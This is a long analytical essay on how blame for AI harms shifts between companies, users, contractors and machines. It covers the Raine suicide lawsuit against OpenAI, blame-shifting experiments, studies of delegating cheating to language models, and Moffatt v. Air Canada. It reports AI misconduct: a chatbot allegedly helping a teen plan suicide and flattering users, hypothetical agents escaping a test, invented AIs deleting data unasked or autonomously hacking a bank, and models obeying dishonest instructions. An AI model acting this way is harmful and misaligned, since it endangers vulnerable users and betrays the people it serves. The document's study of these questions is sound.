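Pilots and safety drivers are paid to take charge when something goes wrong. A company can also blame an ordinary user, most simply by saying that the user misused the product.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. According to TechSpot, he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. They accuse OpenAI in their *First Amended Complaint* of designing the product defectively and failing to warn people about its dangers.

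OpenAI denied liability in November. Its lawyers told the court that the cause of Adam's death, if anything could be called the cause, was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that the company relied partly on its terms of use, which prohibit asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm. The lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and that he had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also claimed he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

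The claim about disguise is the strongest of these. A thief who gets a chatbot's help by posing as a bank's security tester has little basis for complaining that the lie worked, and a company cannot guard against every lie. How far this applies to Adam Raine depends on how convincing his disguises were and on what ChatGPT wrote when he used none.

OpenAI's weakest claim is that this use was unforeseeable. Its terms prohibited the use, and its chatbot had a standard response to it, so the company knew that some users would talk to ChatGPT about suicide. It may have been unable to foresee this particular conversation, but, as with the toy robot that knocked over a child, the question is whether it could foresee this kind of harm.

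The hundred referrals could support either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked, but they also mean that the system detected danger more than a hundred times and the conversations continued. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what else ChatGPT wrote, which the two sides dispute.

A user who breaks a rule in the terms of use is not necessarily the source of the harm. It may not even be fair to blame the user, since blame requires certain capacities, and a suicidal 16-year-old may lack some of them. The rule also protects people only if they can follow it, and the users it is meant to protect are the least likely to be able to.

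The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way it was programmed to act. "Programmed" is imprecise, since the model's behaviour comes largely from training, but his point still holds. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model involved, despite concerns that it flattered its users. The Decoder also notes that an OpenAI developer had called the model "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match what its makers wanted. If a learned tendency to please people helped cause the harm, the misuse defence hides that cause, as the mere-tool view does.

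OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), is gentler than its court filing and does not mention misuse. It expresses sympathy, explains that a defendant has to respond to specific allegations, and says that the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats. It also says that the company's response contains "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". A court does need such facts, because they bear on what caused his death, but they are not the account of OpenAI's decisions that his parents are asking for.

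To make a fair misuse defence, a company would have to show that the user understood the limits on the product and was able to respect them. It would also have to show that the user either did something it had no reason to expect or got past reasonable precautions against a danger it did expect. Showing that the precautions were reasonable means describing and defending them, so the company cannot make the defence properly by talking only about the user. Courts have not yet heard many such arguments in full. OpenAI announced that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more.

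### Terms, sign-offs and contracts

Companies can also decide who will take the blame for an accident before it happens. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its software would choose when to change lanes, but the driver would first have to approve each change by operating the turn signal. Elon Musk said that year that Tesla's new steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but in the same remarks he insisted that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and remained responsible. Elish points out that Tesla elsewhere advertised how autonomous the system was.

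A sign-off like this is fair if the driver checks the road and has the time and the view to do so. After approving a hundred good lane changes in a row, she will probably stop checking, and the company can expect that. Google's engineers decided they could not reasonably solve this problem and changed the direction of their self-driving programme, which shows that other designs were available.

Terms of use can also shift blame for a chatbot's text to its users. Besides the ban on asking about self-harm, OpenAI's lawyers cited a provision in which users agree not to rely too heavily on what ChatGPT tells them. This is good advice, since chatbots make mistakes, but it is a weaker reason to hold users responsible, because a company that sells answers wants people to rely on them and few users read the terms.

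Contracts between businesses are easier to defend. Often one company builds a model and another deploys it in a chatbot, as when Microsoft based its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that both are likely to be corporations, which can negotiate in advance how to share the cost of a malfunction.

Suppose the software firm that sold the hiring model to the bank had a contract that made the bank solely responsible for every decision made with it. The bank has little to complain about if its lawyers read this clause, it got a lower price in return, and it could measure the risk before signing by testing the model on its own past applicants.

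The clause would be much less fair if the firm already knew that the model ranked people low for gaps in their work history and didn't say so. It would also be much less fair if the customer were a small charity that had to accept a standard contract or go without the model, and had no way to test it. A supplier that puts all the responsibility on its customer should at least tell the customer what it knows about how the model tends to behave.

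Even a fair clause has two limits. The rejected applicant never signed it, so it cannot reduce what anyone owes her. It also can determine who pays, but not who is able to explain the decision. Only the software firm knows why it trained the model on ten years of old hiring decisions. If the firm declines to discuss its training data because the bank is "solely responsible", the applicant can sue the bank, but the bank cannot tell her what happened.

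### The contractor

Blame can also move to a firm hired to do part of the work. Testing is an obvious example, because AI developers often hire outside specialists to see whether their models can be made to do something dangerous.

If the break-in at Hugging Face had happened during a test run by such a specialist, who had forgotten to cut the internet connection, the developer could truthfully have said that the contractor misconfigured the test. That would explain how the agents got out. But a setting that is safe enough for one model can be reckless for another, and the contractor could not have known, unless somebody told it, that OpenAI's training had rewarded a model for looking for ways out.

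The developer's claim would be fair if it had told the contractor about the model's known tendencies, specified how to isolate the test, and checked that the contractor had done so. Otherwise the developer is like a hospital that blames an outside laboratory for a wrong result without mentioning that it sent the sample in an unlabelled tube. The contractor may well have been careless too. That would make it answerable for the open connection, but the developer would still be answerable for what came through it.

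Pressure to save money can also shift blame in this direction. Elish's other main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early headlines blamed on human error. A maintenance worker had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. It later emerged that managers had directed workers to carry out and document such tests in a way that cut corners to save time and money. An outside contractor on a fixed fee could easily be in the same position, which is a reason to ask who set the budget and the deadline before deciding whose mistake it was.

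### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

These cases show that blame can move, but not where it would have gone otherwise, because nobody can repeat the Tempe crash with a different suspect. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to that comparison in an experiment. People divided the blame for a harm twice, the second time without the option of blaming the machine, so that the researchers could see who received the machine's share.

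The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research service and trained them to judge "legally relevant fault". Conduct counted as fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, if the harm would probably not have happened without it, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then read two of four invented scenarios, which gave 398 sets of answers, or records. Every scenario involved a loss of $100,000, a user, a victim, and an AI system called GenAIZ that a company, Z Inc., had developed and deployed.

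- In Fake Kidnapping, a man used GenAIZ and some ordinary voice-cloning programs to make recordings of an influencer begging for rescue, and shared them with other fans. A scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom. Nobody knew whether it was the one GenAIZ had made.
- In Weight-Loss Plan, a man passed on a diet from GenAIZ to a friend, with its warning to people with kidney disease, and added his own advice to fast. The friend had kidney disease, ignored the warning, and ended up in hospital because of the fasting.
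- In Leaked Manuscript, an author emailed his unpublished novel to friends. One of them uploaded it to GenAIZ to get feedback written for him. Z Inc. trained the system on the upload, other users got long excerpts out of it, and the author lost his book deal.
- In Data Loss, two neighbours' businesses shared a server. One neighbour asked GenAIZ to speed up his restaurant's website, and it deleted the other's sales records without asking anyone. The victim had set up the server and had ignored two emails advising him to back up his data.

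Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. (In a third round, participants also learned how the law would turn their percentages into money.)

Of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both of their scenarios, 69, or about 36 per cent, gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Participants blamed the system in 97 of the 389 records, or about a quarter. The share was nearly 40 per cent for Leaked Manuscript and 37 per cent for Data Loss, but only 16 per cent for Fake Kidnapping and under 10 per cent for Weight-Loss Plan.

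Some of these participants used the AI system to excuse the company. One, who gave GenAIZ 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data, wrote, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc." Others thought the system could do only what the deployer had allowed, but still gave it a share of the blame. People who attributed more planning, self-control or feeling to the AI systems they used in daily life were barely more likely to blame GenAIZ, and the small correlations could have been due to chance. It seems people can blame a machine without thinking of it as a person.

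Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the machine's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way at first, and then went in different directions:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, deployer takes the whole AI share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
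| Second answer, every share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, deployer's share shrinks | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who gave 10 points to the victim, 55 to the company that had built and deployed the system, and 35 to the user leaked nothing, because all 15 of the machine's points went to the company. The one who answered 12, 47 and 41 explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Compared with the first answer, the victim got 2 more points and the user 6 more, so 8 of the machine's 15 points leaked. The participant who answered 25, 30 and 45 gave the victim 15 more points than the first participant did, and the user 10 more. This total of 25 exceeds the machine's 15 points because the participant also took 10 points away from the company.

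Counted like this, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records in which someone had blamed the AI system, or 73 per cent. It went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. (Nguyen and colleagues ignored tiny changes, of up to one point or a tenth of the machine's share, whichever was larger.)

### Two ways of counting a leak

The figure of 73 per cent assumes that all of the machine's share of the blame should go to the deployer, so a participant who gives even a modest part of it to someone else counts as leaking. Nguyen and colleagues offer reasons for this standard. If GenAIZ were an employee, the law would normally add its fault to its employer's, and a company should not be able to avoid liability by replacing its staff with software. But they do not commit to the view that the deployer should always take the machine's whole share.

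Their second measure keeps the three human parties' original shares in proportion to each other. If the machine's first share was *a* and a party's was *s*, the party's expected new share is 100*s* / (100 − *a*). For the leaked manuscript, the victim's 10 per cent becomes 1,000 / 85, or about 11.8, the deployer's 40 becomes 47.1, and the user's 35 becomes 41.2. On this measure, the person who answered 12, 47 and 41 leaked nothing and only rounded. The person who answered 25, 30 and 45 still leaked about 13 points to the victim and 4 to the user.

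This reduces the count to 26 of 95 records, or 27 per cent. Two records drop out because all of the fault in them went to the machine, which leaves nothing to scale up. In 10 of the 26, the blame went only to the victim, in 13 only to the user, and in 3 to both.

The lower figure is better evidence that people came to judge the victim or the user more harshly. Nobody had told the participants that a company should answer for its software, and it is natural to keep everyone's relative share the same when one party is removed from the list. American courts often divide liability this way when one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. Most of the difference between the two figures probably comes from participants who kept the remaining shares roughly in proportion.

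But scaling up is not neutral either. In the manuscript case, the machine's 15 points were for leaking text that Z Inc. had chosen to train it on. If 6 of them move to the user, he takes on blame for Z Inc.'s choice, on top of the 35 points he already had for uploading the file. So the higher figure is more relevant for anyone who thinks a company should answer for what its system does.

That reasoning works only if the deployer contributed to the harm. In Fake Kidnapping and Weight-Loss Plan, Nguyen and colleagues deliberately gave the deployer no causal role. In Weight-Loss Plan, for example, the diet was safe and fasting caused the harm. One participant wrote of that scenario, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." The principle is admirable, but applying it here holds Z Inc. responsible for an injury that its product did not cause. Roughly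 three-quarters of the records that blamed the AI came from the other two scenarios, so the problem affects the results but does not invalidate them.

There are other reasons for caution. The sample was small, with 97 records from 74 people. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike most juries. They read one paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses or lawyers, and did not discuss the case with anyone. No comparison group answered the question a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some answers may have changed because people thought again. The victims in these scenarios had often been careless, which makes it hard to say that blaming them was wrong. In Data Loss, participants ended up giving the victim 41 per cent of the fault on average. He had not been using GenAIZ, but he had ignored the advice about backups.

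More encouragingly, the shares of fault that participants assigned mostly followed the facts they were given. Before dividing the fault, they read one line on whether each human party had helped cause the harm, and usually also on whether it should have and could have prevented it. When one party had more of these grounds for blame than another, it received at least as much of the fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the shares at random. Participants agreed much less about how much fault to assign, and often gave quite different shares to two parties with the same grounds for blame.

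This suggests that people can rank blame sensibly if they learn early who could have prevented the harm. Within days of the Tempe crash, the public saw a video of the safety driver looking down, but they waited two months for an official report that Uber had left the emergency brakes off.

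## Whether using a machine lowers blame and weakens restraint

The mock jurors judged only cases in which somebody had used an AI system, so we can't tell from their answers whether that person would have been blamed more or less without it. To find out, we have to compare people who delegate to a machine with people who do the job themselves or hand it to someone else. If observers blame machine users less, delegation will appeal to people who expect something to go wrong. People might also behave worse when a machine can act for them, even if observers are no more lenient.

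### Paying for a machine's mistakes

Andreas Mundt said that companies can't hide behind algorithms, meaning that nobody should let them. Feier and colleagues began an early draft of their study with the Lufthansa dispute and asked whether companies can do this in practice. In 2019 they ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university.

Each participant had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. In one group the delegate was another participant. In the other it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers then picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money if it was correct. If it was wrong, the third person missed out on that money, while the participant who had chosen lost nothing directly.

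The third person could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Before finding out what had happened, she entered an amount for each possible case. These are the average amounts, with the probability (p) of seeing a difference at least that large if delegating really made no difference:

| Delegate and outcome | Own work | Delegated | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
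| Human, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Machine, success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |
| Machine, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm got 12.96 units on average and people who had relied on themselves got 8.53, a statistically significant difference. With a human delegate, the difference was small and not significant. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. All the averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

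The results don't quite show that machines offer better cover than people. Showing that requires comparing the effect of delegating to a machine with the effect of delegating to a human, because one effect can be significant and the other not even when they differ by no more than chance would produce. After a failure, delegating to a machine was worth 4.43 extra units and delegating to a human 0.97, a gap of 3.46. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 units for that gap, which gives it a p-value of roughly 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

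After a success, people who had delegated to the algorithm also got 3.22 units more than people who had done their own work, nearly as large a difference as after a failure. The difference after a success was not significant, but if both differences are real, participants may have approved of using the algorithm rather than excused its mistakes.

Participants also made little use of any protection that delegating to a machine gave them. When the delegate was an algorithm, 41 of 73 delegated, compared with 35 of 76 when it was a person, and this difference too could be chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, as a considerate person would with somebody else's money at stake.

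Feier and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people shifted blame onto another person, even one who had no real power over the result. Delegating to a human had no clear effect in their own experiment. Perhaps there was little blame to shift, since getting a puzzle wrong is an honest mistake. They acknowledge that the pattern may be specific to this experiment, and that researchers would have to find it in other settings to rule that out.

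### Henry Brown and the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a more serious, though invented, harm. In their basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out for itself that the best way is to hack into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions.

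Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party. Because they rated each party on a separate scale, they could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less, which the mock jurors could not do.

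In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also considered the AI much more of a cause (80 to 42) and better able to foresee the result.

The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the version with the least AI agency, Brown tells it to infiltrate accounts at the bank. The middle version is the basic story. In the version with the most, Brown only tells the AI about his hopes for a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank. The fourth study then added facts about the company that had developed the AI. The average blame ratings were as follows:

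| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| Brown mentions his plans, AI chooses the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| Brown orders the hack, developer had ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame. They seem to have partly distinguished causing harm from being to blame for it, as we do when we say that storms sank Hart's ship without blaming the storms.

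Carro and Lagnado explain the difference between the first two rows mainly by the AI's autonomy. But the stories also differ in what Brown wanted. In the first he is a "malicious user" who requests a crime, and in the second he requests money. People would blame him less for that however the AI worked. Between the second and third rows the AI becomes more autonomous again and Brown does less, yet the ratings hardly change. Surprisingly, Brown still got 49 for blame in the third story, where he only talked about his political ambitions.

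In the third study, Brown and the AI swapped roles. When the AI told Brown to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, participants gave him a blame score of 94 and the AI 26. When the AI ordered the hack and Brown carried it out, he scored 87 and the AI 57. Across the original and swapped stories, participants blamed the AI less than Brown for the same act. For choosing to hack the bank, the AI scored 74 and Brown 94. For giving the vague instruction, the AI scored 26 and Brown 50. Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the swapped stories separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but these gaps are large.

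### What the developer's presence changes

The fourth study is the most relevant to companies. In one story, the developer's own tests showed that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer failed to run tests that could have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78 in the first story and 82 in the second, and the difference was not statistically significant.

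They rated the developer who had not tested properly as less able to foresee the harm (62 against 81), but they didn't treat this as an excuse.

In the story with the untested AI, Brown went grocery shopping while the AI was working, although the developer expects users to supervise it continuously. These details amount to something like a misuse defence. Participants still gave the developer more than twice as much blame as Brown, but they had just read that the developer had neglected its own tests. A real company would be unlikely to volunteer that while accusing a user of misuse.

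Carro and Lagnado report that adding the developer lowered people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. In the stories where the AI chose the hack, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36, which was just significant, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not. As in the puzzle experiment, this doesn't show that one fell more than the other, and when Carro and Lagnado tested that directly, they found no significant difference. When Brown had ordered the hack, the developer's presence made no difference to his blame. The safer conclusion is that people blame a user who seems innocent less when they hear about a negligent company. It is unclear from this study whether they also blame the AI a little less.

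In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the AI chose the hack, the tool got 79 for blame, the model 70, and Brown only 28, though he got 50 in the basic story for the same behavior. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they hear about. Describing an agent's parts can help investigators find where it failed, but it may also distract the public from the person who started it. When Brown ordered the hack, the technical details did not reduce his blame, and he got 93.

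In the first three studies, participants gave the AI most of the blame whenever it had chosen the hack. Those studies didn't mention a developer, so we don't know how much participants would have blamed one. In the fourth study, participants knew what the developer had done, and they blamed the developer about as much when the system was autonomous as when it was obedient. This suggests that stressing a system's autonomy after an accident will help a negligent developer only if it keeps people from asking what the developer did.

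The developer was at fault in both versions, so the study does not show how people would judge a careful company that was surprised by what its autonomous system did. People might well blame that company less, and they would be right to do so if it was genuinely surprised.

A company that deploys someone else's agent could benefit more, because it is in Brown's position. A bank that tells an agent to increase revenue has not ordered a fraud, and if the agent commits one, people may treat the bank as leniently as they treated Brown when he asked for money. That would be too lenient, because Brown was an ordinary customer of a public service, whereas a bank can decide what its agent can access and check what it does.

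Carro and Lagnado also claim that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible when the AI was autonomous. But Matthias argued that nobody would deserve the blame, and he did not predict that people would stop assigning it. He was also not worried about cases where a developer skips its safety tests. The results fit better with Danaher's prediction that people will look for somebody to punish. In an extreme example mentioned by Feier and colleagues, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed uninvolved passengers after the fatal crash in Tempe.

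### Outrage at algorithms

Some of the best evidence that companies can benefit from using a machine comes from research on discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies based on a hiring program that Amazon developed and abandoned. The program had marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In the first study, participants read about either a program or a human resources specialist who discriminated against women in this way.

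Across the studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. Bigman and colleagues call this the algorithmic outrage deficit. They found it in general samples from the United States and Britain and among Norwegian technology workers, so it does not seem to depend on ignorance of how software works. People also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality than when its employees did.

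The proposed explanation is that people get angry at discrimination because they see prejudice behind it, and they don't think an algorithm can be prejudiced. Some of the anger returned when participants learned that the programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices.

If this is right, a bank whose hiring model turns away parents returning to work can expect less anger than a bank whose recruiter does the same, even though the rejected applicants are no better off. *For Me or Against Me?* suggests that the applicants themselves may be less upset. Its participants reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when an AI had made it, because they assumed the AI was fairer. An applicant who assumes this is also less likely to ask the bank for an explanation.

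The explanation is less secure than the finding about outrage. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the reverse in four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, but rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the conflict, since Bigman worked on both projects. Public attitudes may also be less stable than a single set of experiments suggests, particularly as biased algorithms become better known.

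### Why the findings conflict

Studies comparing blame for machines and humans also have mixed results. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, in studies from 2021 and 2025, people blamed an automated vehicle more than the human involved. In a 2015 study, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In a 2021 study set in agriculture, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision. A 2025 study on mental health care found little difference between AI and humans.

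Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The farming study compared a robot with a person who had made the same choice in its place. The car studies compared a machine and a human who had both contributed to the same accident. People can blame a machine less than they would blame a person in its position, but still more than the person who acted alongside it. In the bank stories, when the AI chose the hack, participants blamed it more than Brown (74 to 50), but less than they blamed Brown when he chose the hack himself (94).

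Neither comparison shows whether using a machine lowers a person's blame. For that we need to compare her blame with what she would have received for acting alone or through someone else. Feier and colleagues made this comparison with money, and Bigman and colleagues made it with companies that used a program or an employee. Feier and colleagues also cite research in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked alone. These results mostly suggest that people are more lenient when a machine is involved, though the puzzle experiment is weak evidence for this.

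Researchers have also measured different reactions. Outrage depends heavily on motive, so it should fall when a discriminatory decision comes from a machine rather than a person who would seem prejudiced. Car accidents usually involve no malice, so replacing the driver with software should reduce anger less. The amount someone deducts from a stranger's pay in a laboratory may be only weakly related to how they would judge a company in the news.

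Even within one survey, people's answers can depend on the kind of responsibility in question. In the bail experiments by Lima and colleagues, people blamed AI and humans to a similar degree but attributed duties, authority and skill much more to the humans. So a company could truthfully report that the public blames its AI as much as it would blame a person, even though the same public thinks people should have been overseeing the work.

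How the machine is described may also affect blame. The bank story says that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously", which invites readers to treat it as a wrongdoer. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. The mock jurors showed little sign of this, so the effect may depend on how lifelike the system seems. People may also expect different conduct from a machine than from a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) proposes this as one reason people treat a language model acting for someone differently from a person doing the same.

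### Asking a machine to cheat

Someone deciding whether to act dishonestly has to face her own conscience as well as other people's judgement. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to a machine makes it easier to act dishonestly.

They used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. All saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

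In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The proportion who were completely honest varied enormously:

- About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.
- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write rules stating what the program should report for each number.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose the data to train the program on. They could pick a set of accurate reports, a set with some inflated reports, or a set in which every report was a six.
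- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a goal by turning a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, and their honesty followed almost exactly the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. A person who writes "if the die shows a one, report a six" has to spell out the lie, but if she turns a dial towards profit, she gets the same money without having to say how. They cite a real rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its marketing used similarly open-ended language, promising "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

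The figure of 15 per cent is hard to interpret because a participant counted as honest only if she chose the most accurate of the seven settings, and someone who set the dial at random would have done so about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants may also have chosen a middle setting because it seemed a reasonable compromise, not because they wanted to cheat moderately. Köbis and colleagues still found the main result when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

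The moral discomfort of spelling out a lie also cannot explain why honesty dropped from 95 to 75 per cent when people wrote explicit rules, a result Köbis and colleagues had not expected. People may find it easier to decide once, in advance, to inflate low numbers than to misreport one roll after another.

Neither study had participants use a dial to instruct another person. The studies show that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions, but not that people would cheat less if they gave the same vague instructions to a human employee.

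### People and machines as accomplices

In the third study, Köbis and colleagues made that comparison for written instructions. They asked 390 people to tell both a human and a machine, in ordinary language, how to report the rolls. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. Participants were about as honest as people who wrote rules for a program, and far more honest than those who used the dial.

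In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35 per cent going to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted their human agents to declare 85 per cent of it and their machine agents 83 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. So using a machine seems to weaken people's restraint only a little when they have to put the request into words.

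The agents themselves differed much more. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 other people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them extra for following instructions. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Many reported honestly instead, though this cost them money.

Language models complied with such requests far more often than people did. With no added warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Compliance fell to around 60 per cent in the tax task, perhaps because the models had learned that tax evasion is wrong. The gap between people and machines remained when each received the instructions written for the other, so subtle differences in wording did not cause it.

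Warnings reduced cheating, but the most convenient ones did not reduce it enough. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the three other models usually still cheated on the die rolls. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best, but a company would have to anticipate each kind of cheating to write such bans. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact rates are out of date, and newer models may refuse more often.

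Even if people made no more dishonest requests of machines than of other people, more of those requests could succeed. A manager who wants an employee to falsify a report has to find one who is willing, and any employee who refuses will know what the manager wanted. Replacing the employee with an obedient machine removes both obstacles. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

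In another study, people could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, but were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Choosing a dishonest agent can be a way of requesting a lie without giving any instruction. A company may be doing much the same when it picks the pricing program with the best record of raising profits and doesn't ask how the program does so.

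These studies involved small sums and strangers recruited online, and they do not show that machines corrupt everyone who uses them. After trying both, 74 per cent of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

People may also behave better when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Unlike in the die-roll task, where every lie benefits the liar, holding back in this game can leave everyone worse off. The same paper cites an experiment in which people delegating to other humans tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, so people can use human intermediaries to be selfish too.

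### Vague instructions

Delegating to a machine seems most dangerous when the person in charge can say what she wants without saying how to get it. Suppose a sales manager tells an AI agent to maximise revenue, and it deceives elderly customers into buying insurance they don't need. Giving that instruction was as easy as turning the dial towards profit. When the deception comes out, she is also in a position like that of Henry Brown, whom people blamed far less when he asked for money than when he ordered the crime. Neither experiment tested both how readily people give such instructions and how much others blame them afterwards, and people might judge a manager more harshly than they judged Brown, since supervising sales is her job.

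Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A company could instead require the manager to state which methods the agent may not use, which would at least make her think about them. Without such a rule, an investigator who asks only what she told the agent to do will get an innocent answer. It would be better to ask what she expected the agent to do and whether she left the method open for that reason, the kind of question that distinguished the two department chairs.

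## How the law treats the claim that the AI did it

The best-known case of a company trying to deny responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to a chatbot on the site, customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's reply linked to a page where the airline explained that it did not accept requests after the trip.

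Moffatt flew both ways at full price and applied for the discount well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The airline's argument was broader than that summary, because it would also have excused Air Canada for a human clerk's mistakes. The airline did not explain why it believed it was not liable.

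Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the submission remarkable. The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for all the information there. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (His figures appear to contain two addition errors of ten dollars each, both at Moffatt's expense.)

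The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental development, since earlier cases had dealt with tools programmed in advance. The ruling has limited authority because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Rivers also applied a negligence standard, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of system the chatbot was, and he seems to have inferred carelessness from the error and the lack of a good explanation for it.

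Rivers responded to the attempt at agency laundering by treating the chatbot as a tool, no different from a static web page. This was enough to decide who owed Moffatt a refund without anyone having to find out why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, or whether it was giving other customers wrong answers about other policies.

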